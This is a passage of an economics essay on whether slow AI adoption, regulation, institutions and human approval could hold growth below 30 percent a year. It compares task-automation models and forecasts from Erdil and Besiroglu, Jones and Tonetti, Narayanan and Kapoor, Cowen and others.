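If hospitals take 20 years to start using AI to schedule appointments, patients wait longer than they need to, but AI developers and chipmakers can carry on much as before. The delay mainly lowers the level of output, not its long-run growth rate. If every new power station for data centres takes ten years to get permission and connect to the grid, the delay slows the feedback loop in which AI helps produce more AI. This reduces growth unless AI becomes productive enough to compensate or the economy finds a quicker source of power.

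A maximum speed of reorganization could be more restrictive than either. If firms could reorganize only as fast as their managers could understand and approve the changes, even free and perfect AI would not push actual growth above the rate that speed allows. But the limit would rise if AI agents took over some of the managers' work, so a limit measured in today's firms might not hold in the future.

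## How long must a rollout take to keep growth below 30 percent a year?

If AI eventually raises output a hundredfold, the rollout must take at least 18 years to keep growth below 30 percent a year. That minimum applies when output rises by the same percentage every year. If the last tasks AI takes over bring most of the gain, as several economic models imply, the rollout might have to last 60 years or more.

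### If output rises by the same percentage every year

The minimum length of a rollout depends on G, the factor by which output rises in total:

minimum years = ln G / ln 1.3

The table also shows how fast output would grow if the same gains took 30 or 40 years.

| Total gain | Minimum years | Growth if it takes 30 years | Growth if it takes 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.6 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
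| 10-fold | 8.8 | 8.0% | 5.9% |
| 100-fold | 17.6 | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| 1,000-fold | 26.3 | 25.9% | 18.9% |
| 10,000-fold | 35.1 | 35.9% | 25.9% |

These gains include ordinary growth. If other improvements would have added 2 percent a year anyway, a hundredfold gain from AI alone has to take about 19 years to keep total growth below 30 percent a year. A small gain can't produce explosive growth, however quickly it arrives. Jones and Tonetti calculate an 18 percent gain from AI that does all cognitive work, which would leave growth below 30 percent even if it all came in a single year.

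Erdil and Besiroglu give an example in which a ten-thousandfold gain takes 80 years, or about 12 percent growth a year. They consider this implausibly slow and think the slowest plausible transition, from AI's first noticeable effect on the economy to full automation, would take 30 to 40 years.

They start from studies of how much more computation developers would need to train AI that can do everything than to train AI that affects the economy. The largest plausible gap is a factor of about ten billion. Figures elsewhere in their paper show the price of computation halving roughly every 2.5 years, and better algorithms for image recognition halving the computation needed every 9 to 16 months. If these trends continued and applied to AI in general, they would close the gap in 19 to 29 years, even if developers never spent more.

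The judgement dates from 2023–24, so it does not reflect AI's progress since then. It is also about how long AI needs to become capable of the work, and firms could take longer to put it to use.

Even a transition of 30 to 40 years would keep growth below 30 percent a year in many cases, if the gain arrived evenly. Growth would exceed that rate only if output rose more than 2,600-fold in 30 years or 36,000-fold in 40. Erdil and Besiroglu's better argument for explosive growth is that most of the gain would probably arrive near the end of the transition.

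### Why the last tasks could bring most of the gain

In Erdil and Besiroglu's task model, automation multiplies output by

f<sup>(1 − r)/r</sup>

Here f is the share of tasks that people still do, and r measures how easily tasks can replace one another. When r is −1, the elasticity of substitution is one half and the formula becomes 1/f<sup>2</sup>. Output is four times as high when people do half of all tasks, and a hundred times as high when they do a tenth.

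Suppose AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year. Output grows at an annual rate of 2 percent at first, 4 percent when half the tasks remain, and 20 percent when a tenth remain. The table gives growth over selected full years, which is slightly higher because the rate rises during the year.

| Year | Tasks people do at the start of the year | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|
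| 1 | 100% | 2% |
| 51 | 50% | 4% |
| 81 | 20% | 11% |
| 91 | 10% | 23% |
| 93 | 8% | 31% |
| 96 | 5% | 56% |
| 99 | 2% | 300% |

Automation proceeds at a constant pace, but growth stays below 30 percent a year for 92 years and then exceeds it, because each automated task raises output more when people have fewer tasks left. When AI takes over one of a hundred tasks, the workers who did it add only about 1 percent to the effort on each of the others. When it takes over one of the last two, effort on the remaining task doubles and the economy has one bottleneck instead of two, so output rises fourfold.

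In this example, if adoption stopped when people still did a tenth of all tasks, output would end up a hundred times as high. Growth would reach 21 percent in the final year of automation and then fall to zero, unless people got better at their remaining tasks or technology improved in some other way. Starting the process 20 years later would not change the 21 percent peak.

A rollout may therefore have to last much longer than the simple arithmetic suggests. The next table shows the minimum length that keeps growth below 30 percent a year under three assumptions about the rollout's pace, all with r at −1. In the S-shaped rollout, AI takes over tasks slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and the length is the time it takes to go from 1 to 99 percent of its eventual extent.

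| Total gain | Tasks people keep | Output grows evenly | S-shaped rollout | Same number of tasks each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 32% | 9 years | 20 years | 15 years |
| 100-fold | 10% | 18 years | 36 years | 64 years |
| 1,000-fold | 3% | 26 years | 49 years | about 220 years |
| 10,000-fold | 1% | 35 years | 57 years | about 700 years |

If the rollout covers the same number of tasks each year, the ten-thousandfold gain over 80 years would be uneven. Output would grow slowly for decades and then rise fivefold in the final year, instead of growing 12 percent every year.

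An S-shaped rollout produces less extreme growth because adoption slows as each remaining task becomes most valuable. It is also closer to how earlier technologies spread. If AI took over tasks along a curve as steep as electricity's in American factories between 1899 and 1929, growth would peak at about 15 percent a year for a hundredfold gain and about 25 percent for a ten-thousandfold gain. Adoption as slow as electricity's could therefore keep growth below 30 percent a year even if AI eventually did almost every task.

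This depends on firms automating the last tasks late and slowly. They would have a strong reason to hurry, since automating a task is worth far more when it is one of the few bottlenecks left. But firms may leave those tasks until last because they are the hardest to automate.

### If AI can supply only a limited amount of work

The formula assumes that AI supplies unlimited work on every task it takes over. But Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force.

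Suppose instead that AI supplies n times as much effort on each task as people did before. With r at −1, automation then multiplies output by

1 / (f<sup>2</sup> + (1 − f)/n)

If AI again takes over one percentage point of tasks a year and supplies n times as much effort as people did, growth peaks at roughly √n percent. That is about 3 percent if n is 9 and about 10 percent if n is 100. For growth to pass 30 percent, n would have to be about 700.

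When AI's effort is limited, the automated tasks become the bottleneck and the late burst disappears. Automating another task then helps less than building more computing capacity. Growth depends on how quickly the economy can build chips, power stations and robots, so delays in reinvestment matter more than the order in which firms automate tasks.

### What past automation implies about the future

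Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation in their model on American history. In their March 2026 draft, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so tasks are even worse substitutes than in the example above.

One reason they give for such a low elasticity is that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, while the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have responded to falling prices by spending a larger share of their income on them.

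To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that had been essential in each industry since at least 1950, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one by various dates. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. That works out to machines taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

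They calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. But better machines did little good on tasks that firms had already automated. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of later growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared, even if machines had improved just as much. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation.

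These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation had been half as fast, the calculated advantage of machines would fall from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how consistent the answers are.

To look ahead, they add research to the model, which creates a feedback loop they call a flywheel. Output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They run the flywheel at two speeds, one based on American business as a whole and one that assumes every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry. They consider three possible endings for each.

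| | Business as a whole | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes after 2100 | Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 |
| People's share shrinks towards zero | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% | Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 |
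| People keep 3% of tasks | Growth falls to about 0.5% | Growth falls to the rate at which people improve |

In May 2026 slides, Jones gives higher growth figures for the fast scenario, 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040. The dates are best read as years elapsed, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth at about twice America's long-run average. The simulated economy takes about 20 years of computer-like progress everywhere to reach growth of 10 to 13 percent, and nearly 40 years to reach the explosion.

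Weak links postpone the gains because growth depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks that people still do. In the model, as long as the division of income between capital and labour stays stable, machines would have to take over about 17 percent of the remaining human tasks every year for output to grow by 30 percent a year. That is ten times the historical rate of automation.

The 19 percent figure is sensitive to a measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.95. At 0.97, long-run growth would be 32 percent, and at 1 or above it would explode. They assume that capital ends up with 36 percent of income in this case, but the formula and inputs in the draft imply 41 percent, which would raise the measure above 1. Changing the measure this much makes little difference to growth over the next few decades.

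### Would unlimited software make much difference?

Even instant adoption can have a small effect if AI improves only a small part of the economy. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, and Jones calculates that suddenly giving everyone unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent.

The calculation uses

gain factor = (1 / (1 − s))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

where s is software's share of the economy and σ is the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of one half gives the 2 percent gain. The elasticity of 0.3 in the March draft gives 0.9 percent, and an elasticity of three quarters gives about 6 percent.

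The history of computing makes the result less surprising. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's point that an ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive.

The formula also gives modest gains for much broader automation. Conversable Economist reports another calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives the same result with an elasticity of 0.2.

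These calculations hold everything else fixed. They treat an unlimited supply of today's software as more and better versions of the programs people already use. But if cheap programming let firms build software that did their accounting, ran their warehouses and designed their products, it would automate work well beyond the 2 percent. The calculations therefore estimate the value of cheaper software well, but they are a poor guide to the value of AI that uses software to take over other jobs.

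### Disagreements about timing

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly argue that AI will take over the remaining tasks much sooner. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work around the end of this decade, and thinks Jones's slower scenario implies that this won't happen until the 2040s or later. He thinks this difference in timing explains nearly all of the gap between his growth forecast and Jones's.

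His main objection is to the historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023. Past machines could each do only a few things, so every new task needed its own invention, and the hardest tasks took decades. He argues that AI passed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned from one task to others. As evidence he cites a finding by the research organization METR that AI can complete longer and longer tasks. He expects the same pattern in physical work, where he thinks the main obstacles are now ordinary hardware engineering problems.

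This last step is the weakest part of his case. Rapid progress on cognitive tasks is good evidence that office work will be automated faster than the historical rate, but it is weaker evidence about physical work such as rewiring an old building. Jones uses self-driving cars to show how long physical tasks can take. Driverless vehicles finished a desert race organized by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and the transition to them is still under way more than 20 years later. Bayesian Investor's dates are also for when AI could do the work, and adoption would take more time.

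The two scenarios use the same low elasticity of substitution, but faster improvement in machines is enough to bring the explosion forward from after 2100 to before 2060. This suggests that he is wrong to attribute the slow growth in the model almost entirely to the low elasticity, and it supports his decision to focus on the pace of automation.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises several objections to an earlier version of the paper. In the model, new ideas improve machines for all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey argues that companies would direct research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. He also doubts that research would keep working as it has. AI could help scientists combine earlier findings and choose better experiments, and it could speed up AI research, which the model doesn't separate from other research.

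These changes would bring the gains sooner. The gains might also be more sudden, because research aimed at bottlenecks would shorten the slow final stretch that keeps growth below 30 percent a year in an S-shaped rollout. Coey hasn't modeled these changes, so he can't say how many years sooner growth would accelerate.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Davidson et al., 2026) partly fills this gap. It models an economy in which different kinds of innovation support one another and finds that output can head towards infinity despite bottlenecks, if task automation advances fast enough.

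Erdil and Besiroglu disagree with Jones and Tonetti mainly about timing. Both pairs expect growth to explode if AI eventually does everything, and the largest gains to come last. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition would take at most 30 to 40 years, whereas Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario takes more than 75.

### Disagreements about a permanent limit

Growth would have a permanent limit only if people always had to do some necessary task. Jones and Tonetti don't claim to know whether any such task exists. They chose the 3 percent figure to illustrate the possibility. Historical data can't confirm it, because growth looks almost the same for decades whether or not people keep doing those tasks. Their examples of work that people may do for at least several more decades include caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten classroom and negotiating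 a delicate business deal.

Bayesian Investor replies that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. People may keep doing others, such as professional sports, without slowing growth, because those tasks aren't needed to build more factories or robots. This challenges the assumption that every task is essential. If people insisted on human nurses and athletes, the rest of output could still grow rapidly. But as everything else became cheap, people would probably spend a growing share of their income on human services, which would then count for more in measured growth. Laws that reserve work for people could have a similar effect.

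One of Coey's objections concerns how fast the economy could grow if people kept some tasks. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, so better machines never make people better at their own work. Coey suggests that people and machines may often work together on the bottleneck tasks. A negotiator with an AI adviser, for instance, might improve every year.

In the capped case, long-run growth equals the rate at which people improve at their remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti set this rate at 0.5 percent a year, partly by asking themselves how much better today's graduates would be than those of 1950 at writing an essay without a computer. If AI tools helped people improve at their remaining tasks by 5 percent a year, growth would eventually be capped at about 5 percent, well above today's rate.

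Coey's proposal to add digital workers to the model would remove the cap only if those workers could do every task. In the model, machines can already replace people completely at any task where machines are cheaper, so adding digital workers would do little for a task that AI couldn't perform at all.

Even if AI did everything, the economy would eventually run into limits other than human labor. Bayesian Investor expects energy to become one of the main weak links after 2030. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that sunlight could supply about a thousand times as much energy as the world uses now, and that people could build on nearly a hundred times as much land as they have. If the economy needed land and energy in the same proportions as today, output could still rise about a hundredfold. They conclude that growth could be explosive before reaching that limit if the transition to full automation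 took 20 years or less. That is close to the 18 years a hundredfold gain would take at 30 percent growth a year.

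## Can institutions and regulation hold the pace down for decades?

Institutions and regulation could probably delay AI's effects by decades in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm. Holding growth down permanently would be much harder. Governments would have to restrict AI across a large part of the economy, keep the restrictions even as the economic losses from them grew, and persuade other countries to do the same.

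### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay that every stage from inventing an AI method to putting it to general use has its own speed limit. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first stage, and organizations, laws and customs still have to adapt.

Much of their evidence comes from decisions that can seriously harm people. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts individual behaviour or risk, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of this software relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. None of it used transformers, the design behind modern language models.

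One of their examples shows why caution can be sensible. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That made it look accurate on old records, but with a new patient a prediction is useful only before the doctor has concluded that the patient has sepsis.

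Regulation often enforces this caution. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for AI it classes as high-risk. Accidents can also lead to new rules. Automated trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices fell suddenly. Afterwards, new safeguards allowed markets to halt trading automatically.

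The essay also predicts slow change outside dangerous uses, because people need time to change their habits. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

### Does AI have to be used in order to improve?

If these were the only obstacles, AI could keep improving while firms fell further behind. As in Nelson and Phelps's models, slow adoption would then lower output but not its long-run growth rate. But Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that slow adoption slows the technology itself. According to Narayanan's slides, AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing.

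AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any human, needed only a few hours because it could play against itself and its mistakes did no harm. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, since a better car can drive in more places and collect more useful data. But progress has taken more than two decades, because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road at each stage.

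Firms don't write down much of what their office workers know, and privacy concerns limit what they share with AI companies. AI may therefore have to learn separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Discoveries in medicine or economic policy may also require experiments on people, which societies rightly limit.

This could limit the pace. Suppose a company can safely expand its fleet of driverless cars tenfold every three years, and its system needs the experience of ten million cars. Starting with ten cars, the company needs six expansions, which take 18 years however much computing power it buys.

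The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. The group, which expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within about a decade, argues that the limit on the speed of adoption comes from how much data today's AI needs, and that future AI will need less. In the example, a system that learned as well from a thousandth of the data would need only ten thousand cars, which the company would reach in nine years.

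The comparison leaves out the roughly sixteen years a teenager has already spent learning how people and objects move. Licensing authorities also accept a short driving test partly because they know how human drivers tend to fail. They would probably want much more evidence about an unfamiliar system, even if it had learned quickly. Better use of data would therefore shorten training more than it would shorten safety testing.

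If AI depends on real use to improve, slow adoption can lower long-run growth. In the earlier model where research depended on actual output, slow catch-up reduced growth from 30 to 10 percent a year. The same equations apply if research depends on experience from use instead of money. But AI probably depends on use more in some fields than in others. A computer can check many mathematical proofs and pieces of code without anyone putting them to use, but few such checks exist for nursing and construction. AI would then improve quickly in some fields and slowly in others, which would spread the gains over time.

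### What they later clarified

In a September 2025 post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if AI keeps improving rapidly, and that they don't expect progress to stall. Neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should therefore change anyone's confidence in their view.

They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A developer can offer a feature to hundreds of millions of people at once, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day.

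According to the post, individuals tend to change slowly but predictably, while institutions are much less predictable. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernizing. If many institutions that the economy depends on behaved this way, slow adoption could cap output for generations.

The post adds that AI often speeds up work that was not a bottleneck. Earlier technologies have already made many of the easy improvements, and regulation or other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place. In legal services, competition can also use up the gains, since a lawsuit may not end any sooner if both sides can write twice as many documents.

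AI as Normal Technology applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself, because a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. According to a footnote, though, the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement. The original essay argues that change will be gradual for decades, but it declines to predict what will happen after advanced AI has spread through the economy, so it makes no claim about a permanent cap.

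### Are cautious professions really slow to adopt AI?

The AI Futures Project considers the evidence from predictive software out of date. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its computers and train its staff, whereas a doctor who wants advice from a chatbot can just ask. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

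These figures are hard to reconcile with the American Medical Association survey cited in AI as Normal Technology. Most doctors in that survey used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The surveys used different questions and may have reached different kinds of doctors. Neither measures how much clinical work AI does. Even doctors who regularly use a chatbot may only ask it to check a treatment plan for mistakes, while remaining responsible for the decision.

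Radiology also suggests that individuals' use of AI is a poor guide to how a profession will change. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. According to Narayanan's slides, forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, though they apparently have not identified anything radiologists do better than AI.

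The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest adopters will set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious. This is plausible where bold firms can take customers from cautious ones. An accounting firm that refuses to use AI may lose clients to one that uses it. But a builder can't choose a faster planning office, and a drug company can't switch to a faster regulator and still sell in the same country. Where everyone depends on a slow institution, that institution sets the pace, as weak links do in Jones and Tonetti's model.

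The group's forecast depends mostly on AI companies, governments and armed forces adopting AI quickly. The group acknowledges that there are more barriers in industry, especially where firms need robots or have to refit factories. Fast adoption inside AI companies would be good evidence of rapid AI progress, but weaker evidence about output in the rest of the economy.

### Cowen's half a percentage point

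Cowen is optimistic about AI's abilities but guesses that it will add only about half a percentage point a year to growth. He points to the size of slow-moving sectors and to bottlenecks that become more important as AI improves. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the FDA would still have to approve them. Until the FDA worked faster, better research would do little to increase the number of new drugs. AI could still help by making the approved drugs more effective.

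He also uses the O-ring model, in which the worst performer sets the quality of the whole result, as when basketball opponents keep shooting past a team's weakest defender. He argues that people will soon be the weakest performers where they work with AI, and that they won't be able to make much use of its extra intelligence. This limit lasts only as long as people have to take part in the work.

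He argues from history that technologies usually spread more slowly than even well-informed observers expect, though he thinks AI will spread faster than electricity did. He also notes that growth in North America has rarely been far from 2 percent. He says he can't fully explain why, and concludes that anyone else who can't should be wary of predicting growth far from that rate. This is a good reason for caution, but the record comes from a period when machines could not replace most human labour.

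Finally, Cowen noted that market prices in early 2025 did not imply a rapid transformation, even though traders knew about AI. If investors expected to become much richer soon, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates should rise. Prices are therefore useful evidence of what investors expect over the next decade or two, but much weaker evidence about an acceleration that begins in 2055.

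None of these arguments supports an estimate of half a point of extra annual growth over, say, two points. After 30 years, an extra half point a year would make the economy only about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise be, while two extra points would make it about 79 percent larger.

### Could present institutions survive explosive growth?

Samuel Hammond argues in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that today's institutions could not survive even a fraction of the pace that Erdil and Besiroglu describe. He expects AI to speed up growth considerably for a time as it spreads from sector to sector, but he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent a year.

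Erdil and Besiroglu treat China's growth of 10 to 15 percent as evidence that economies can expand very quickly. Hammond replies that China started from a much lower income. He writes that a person can survive a car accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but that accelerating from 60 to 600 in the same time could be deadly.

If planning permission for a new power line takes ten years and output grows by 30 percent a year, the economy will be nearly 14 times as large by the time construction starts. The line would have been designed for a small fraction of demand by then. To keep up, a government would have to approve projects much faster or override many objections.

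Hammond therefore thinks that anyone who forecasts that growth will break through such barriers is also forecasting "massive property rights violations" and a change of regime. He makes a good case that explosive growth is incompatible with current procedures, but governments might change them, especially if they feared falling behind a rival. How long the barriers would last depends on what people would gain by removing them.

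### Would large gains break the restrictions?

Erdil and Besiroglu expect most restrictions on AI to fail. They discuss limits on large training runs, bans on unsupervised AI in places such as courts and hospitals, and intellectual property laws that keep data from developers. Because AI might multiply output many times over, they argue, businesses would have strong reasons to evade such rules and governments to repeal them.

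Limits on training runs would also weaken as algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given result halved every 9 to 16 months, as it did in image recognition, a system that needed 1,000 times the legal limit today could be trained within that limit after about 7 to 13 years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring ever smaller computers.

Their historical example is England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled machines and blueprints out of the country, and skilled workers left despite a ban on emigration. By the 1840s the policies seemed futile, and the government repealed them.

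This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology from its rivals, but weaker evidence about rules for using a technology at home. England was trying to stop other countries from building machines, while its own factories used them freely. A regulator can inspect a hospital more easily than a customs officer can find every hidden blueprint, and the hospital can lose its licence if it breaks the rules.

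Nuclear power is the strongest example of restrictions that lasted. Public opposition severely limited it in many places. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. An accident at a power station mainly harms the country that built it. They expect careless AI adoption to mainly harm the country responsible too, so they see little reason for countries to compete by lowering safety standards. They exclude military AI from this argument.

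Erdil and Besiroglu think AI will be more like nuclear weapons, because it offers military advantages and far greater economic gains than nuclear power. Countries without nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, but if AI could do most human work, a country that banned it would have no comparable substitute.

But that pressure might take decades to build. In Erdil and Besiroglu's task model, automating the last tasks brings most of the gain, so restrictions would reduce output relatively little at first and much more as AI took over the unrestricted tasks. A country might tolerate a rule for thirty years and then come under intense pressure to repeal it, which would make delay more likely than a permanent cap.

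Competition doesn't always favour the least careful adopter. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of driverless cars, where Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader in safety, while Cruise expanded aggressively and lost its licence. Regulation can also speed up adoption by making a technology easier to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor credit a US law of 2000 that recognized electronic signatures with helping online commerce, and clear federal rules in 2016 with helping small drones spread.

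### The European postponement and the developers' pauses

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Until they apply, these duties do not directly slow the use or development of AI, although some companies may have held back in anticipation. The postponement is consistent with Erdil and Besiroglu's claim that governments come under pressure to relax restrictions, but the duties remain in the law.

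AI developers' voluntary pauses in 2026 slowed development. A pause also delays the use of the next model, but customers can keep using existing ones. In the Census survey, the share of American businesses using AI continued to rise that year. The pauses show that developers will sometimes accept a delay, but they are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown because a developer can end its own pause at any time.

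### What economists expect if AI progresses rapidly

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives the most direct evidence of how much economists expect frictions to matter. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

One set of questions asked respondents to assume rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms all software engineers and runs businesses as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots do almost all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. The AI experts' growth figures in the table come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

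| Median forecast of annual US growth | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts, rapid AI progress | 3.7% | 5.3% |

Growth was 2.4 percent in 2025, according to the summary that Cowen quotes in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Economists expected about 2.5 percent without assuming rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that rapid progress would make the US economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than it would be under that baseline forecast.

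Both groups therefore expect growth to stay far below 30 percent two decades after AI becomes able to do an enormous range of human work. But the economists expect growth to barely change between 2030 and 2050, while the AI experts expect it to keep rising.

Some economists mentioned the long lags of earlier technologies, the time needed to build power plants and data centres, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. Others expected war, an ageing population or people leaving the workforce to offset some of the gains. The forecasts therefore reflect more than the effect of slow adoption. They also rely partly on the same history that Cowen uses, so they don't independently confirm his view.

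The economists were very uncertain. Their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 percent under rapid progress. The forecasts also end in 2050, so they can't show whether growth is permanently capped or accelerates a few years later.

### What would a lasting cap require?

Only broad restrictions would keep the total gain small. The next table applies Erdil and Besiroglu's task formula to laws that reserve some tasks for people, assuming AI supplies unlimited work on all the others. At an elasticity of 0.3, the figure Jones and Tonetti use, tasks are harder to substitute for one another.

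| Tasks reserved for people | Total gain, elasticity 0.5 | Total gain, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 1,100-fold | 150-fold |
| 10% | 100-fold | 27-fold |
| 25% | 16-fold | 7-fold |
| 50% | 4-fold | 2.7-fold |

Even if the law reserved 3 percent of tasks for people forever, output could rise more than a hundredfold before those tasks limited it. To keep the gain to a few times today's output, the law would have to reserve roughly a quarter to a half of all tasks. Rules covering only medicine and the courts would not be enough unless other work depended very heavily on those fields.

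The restrictions would also have to last, because repealing them late could produce a burst of growth. Suppose the best available technology improves by 10 percent a year for 30 years, while rules limit the technology in use to improving by 2 percent a year. If the two start at the same level, the best technology ends up nearly 10 times as good as the technology in use. If the rules are then repealed and firms close 5 percent of the gap each year, as in Nelson and Phelps's second model, the technology in use initially improves at about 43 percent a year. The logistic model would produce no such burst, because it caps that rate at 5 percent a year.

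Finally, most of the world would have to adopt the restrictions. Suppose countries with 80 percent of world output restrict AI and grow by 2 percent a year, while the rest allow it and grow by 30 percent. World growth is less than 8 percent in the first year. After ten years, the countries that allow AI produce about three quarters of world output, and world growth is about 23 percent.

The restrictive countries could slow the others by refusing to sell them chips or other essential equipment. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could keep other countries from getting powerful AI for long. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would need unprecedented international cooperation and increasingly intrusive surveillance.

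## Does human attention and approval set a maximum speed?

If a person had to approve everything AI did, the economy could use AI's work only as fast as people could check it. Better AI doesn't give people more time, so more spending on AI might not raise this maximum speed. It would limit growth permanently only if people kept insisting on approval and never got much faster at giving it. In software, AI already writes code faster than people can review it, and one company that researchers studied during this change responded mostly by reviewing less.

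### Managers as a limit on growth

The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that a firm grows only as fast as its managers can absorb new people and projects. Hiring more managers doesn't solve the problem at once because, according to *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, new managers take up the time of experienced ones, who already have a more complicated business to run. A firm that keeps growing fast becomes less efficient, so far-sighted firms usually follow a period of fast growth with a slower one, a pattern economists call the Penrose effect.

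If, for example, each manager can train one newcomer every five years without neglecting other work, the management team can grow by about 20 percent a year, however much money the firm has. Firms can raise this limit by preparing experienced people in advance. *The dynamics of Japanese firm growth in U.S. Industries* reports that Japanese companies in the United States were better able to keep growing if they sent more staff from abroad and had more experience at home before entering the market.

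*Time preference and the Penrose effect in a two-class model* (Uzawa 1969) brought the idea into growth theory as an adjustment cost, so each extra dollar of investment adds less growth than the last. Whether this sets a maximum speed depends on how steeply the cost of growing rises. The table compares two illustrative cost functions. In the first, growing at rate x costs x + 10x<sup>2</sup> per dollar of capital, as in the earlier example. In the second, it costs x / (1 − x/0.2), which rises without limit as growth approaches 20 percent a year.

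| Yearly investment per dollar of capital | Growth, first cost formula | Growth, second cost formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| 30 cents | 13% | 12% |
| 60 cents | 20% | 15% |
| $3 | 50% | 19% |

Only the second formula caps growth, but the two are almost impossible to tell apart at ordinary growth rates. So the fact that firms have always found it costly to grow quickly doesn't prove that a maximum speed exists.

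The economist Robert Lucas used a related idea in 1978 to explain why firms differ in size. In his theory, better managers have a wider span of control, meaning they oversee more people or work, but every manager gets less from each added worker or machine than from the one before. In a common version of the theory, a manager with ten times as many workers and machines produces about six times as much. This is a softer limit than a fixed number of hours for approval, because more AI workers would always add some output.

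AI could also widen the span. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) models a company that assigns each task to a person or an AI system, whichever costs less after allowing for risk. In this model, AI leads to fewer layers of management and wider spans. Banerjee and Singh assume that the cost of more capable AI rises no faster than the cost of more skilled people. They contrast their model with a 2025 one by Xu and colleagues, in which spans don't always widen as AI improves.

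### A simple model of approval

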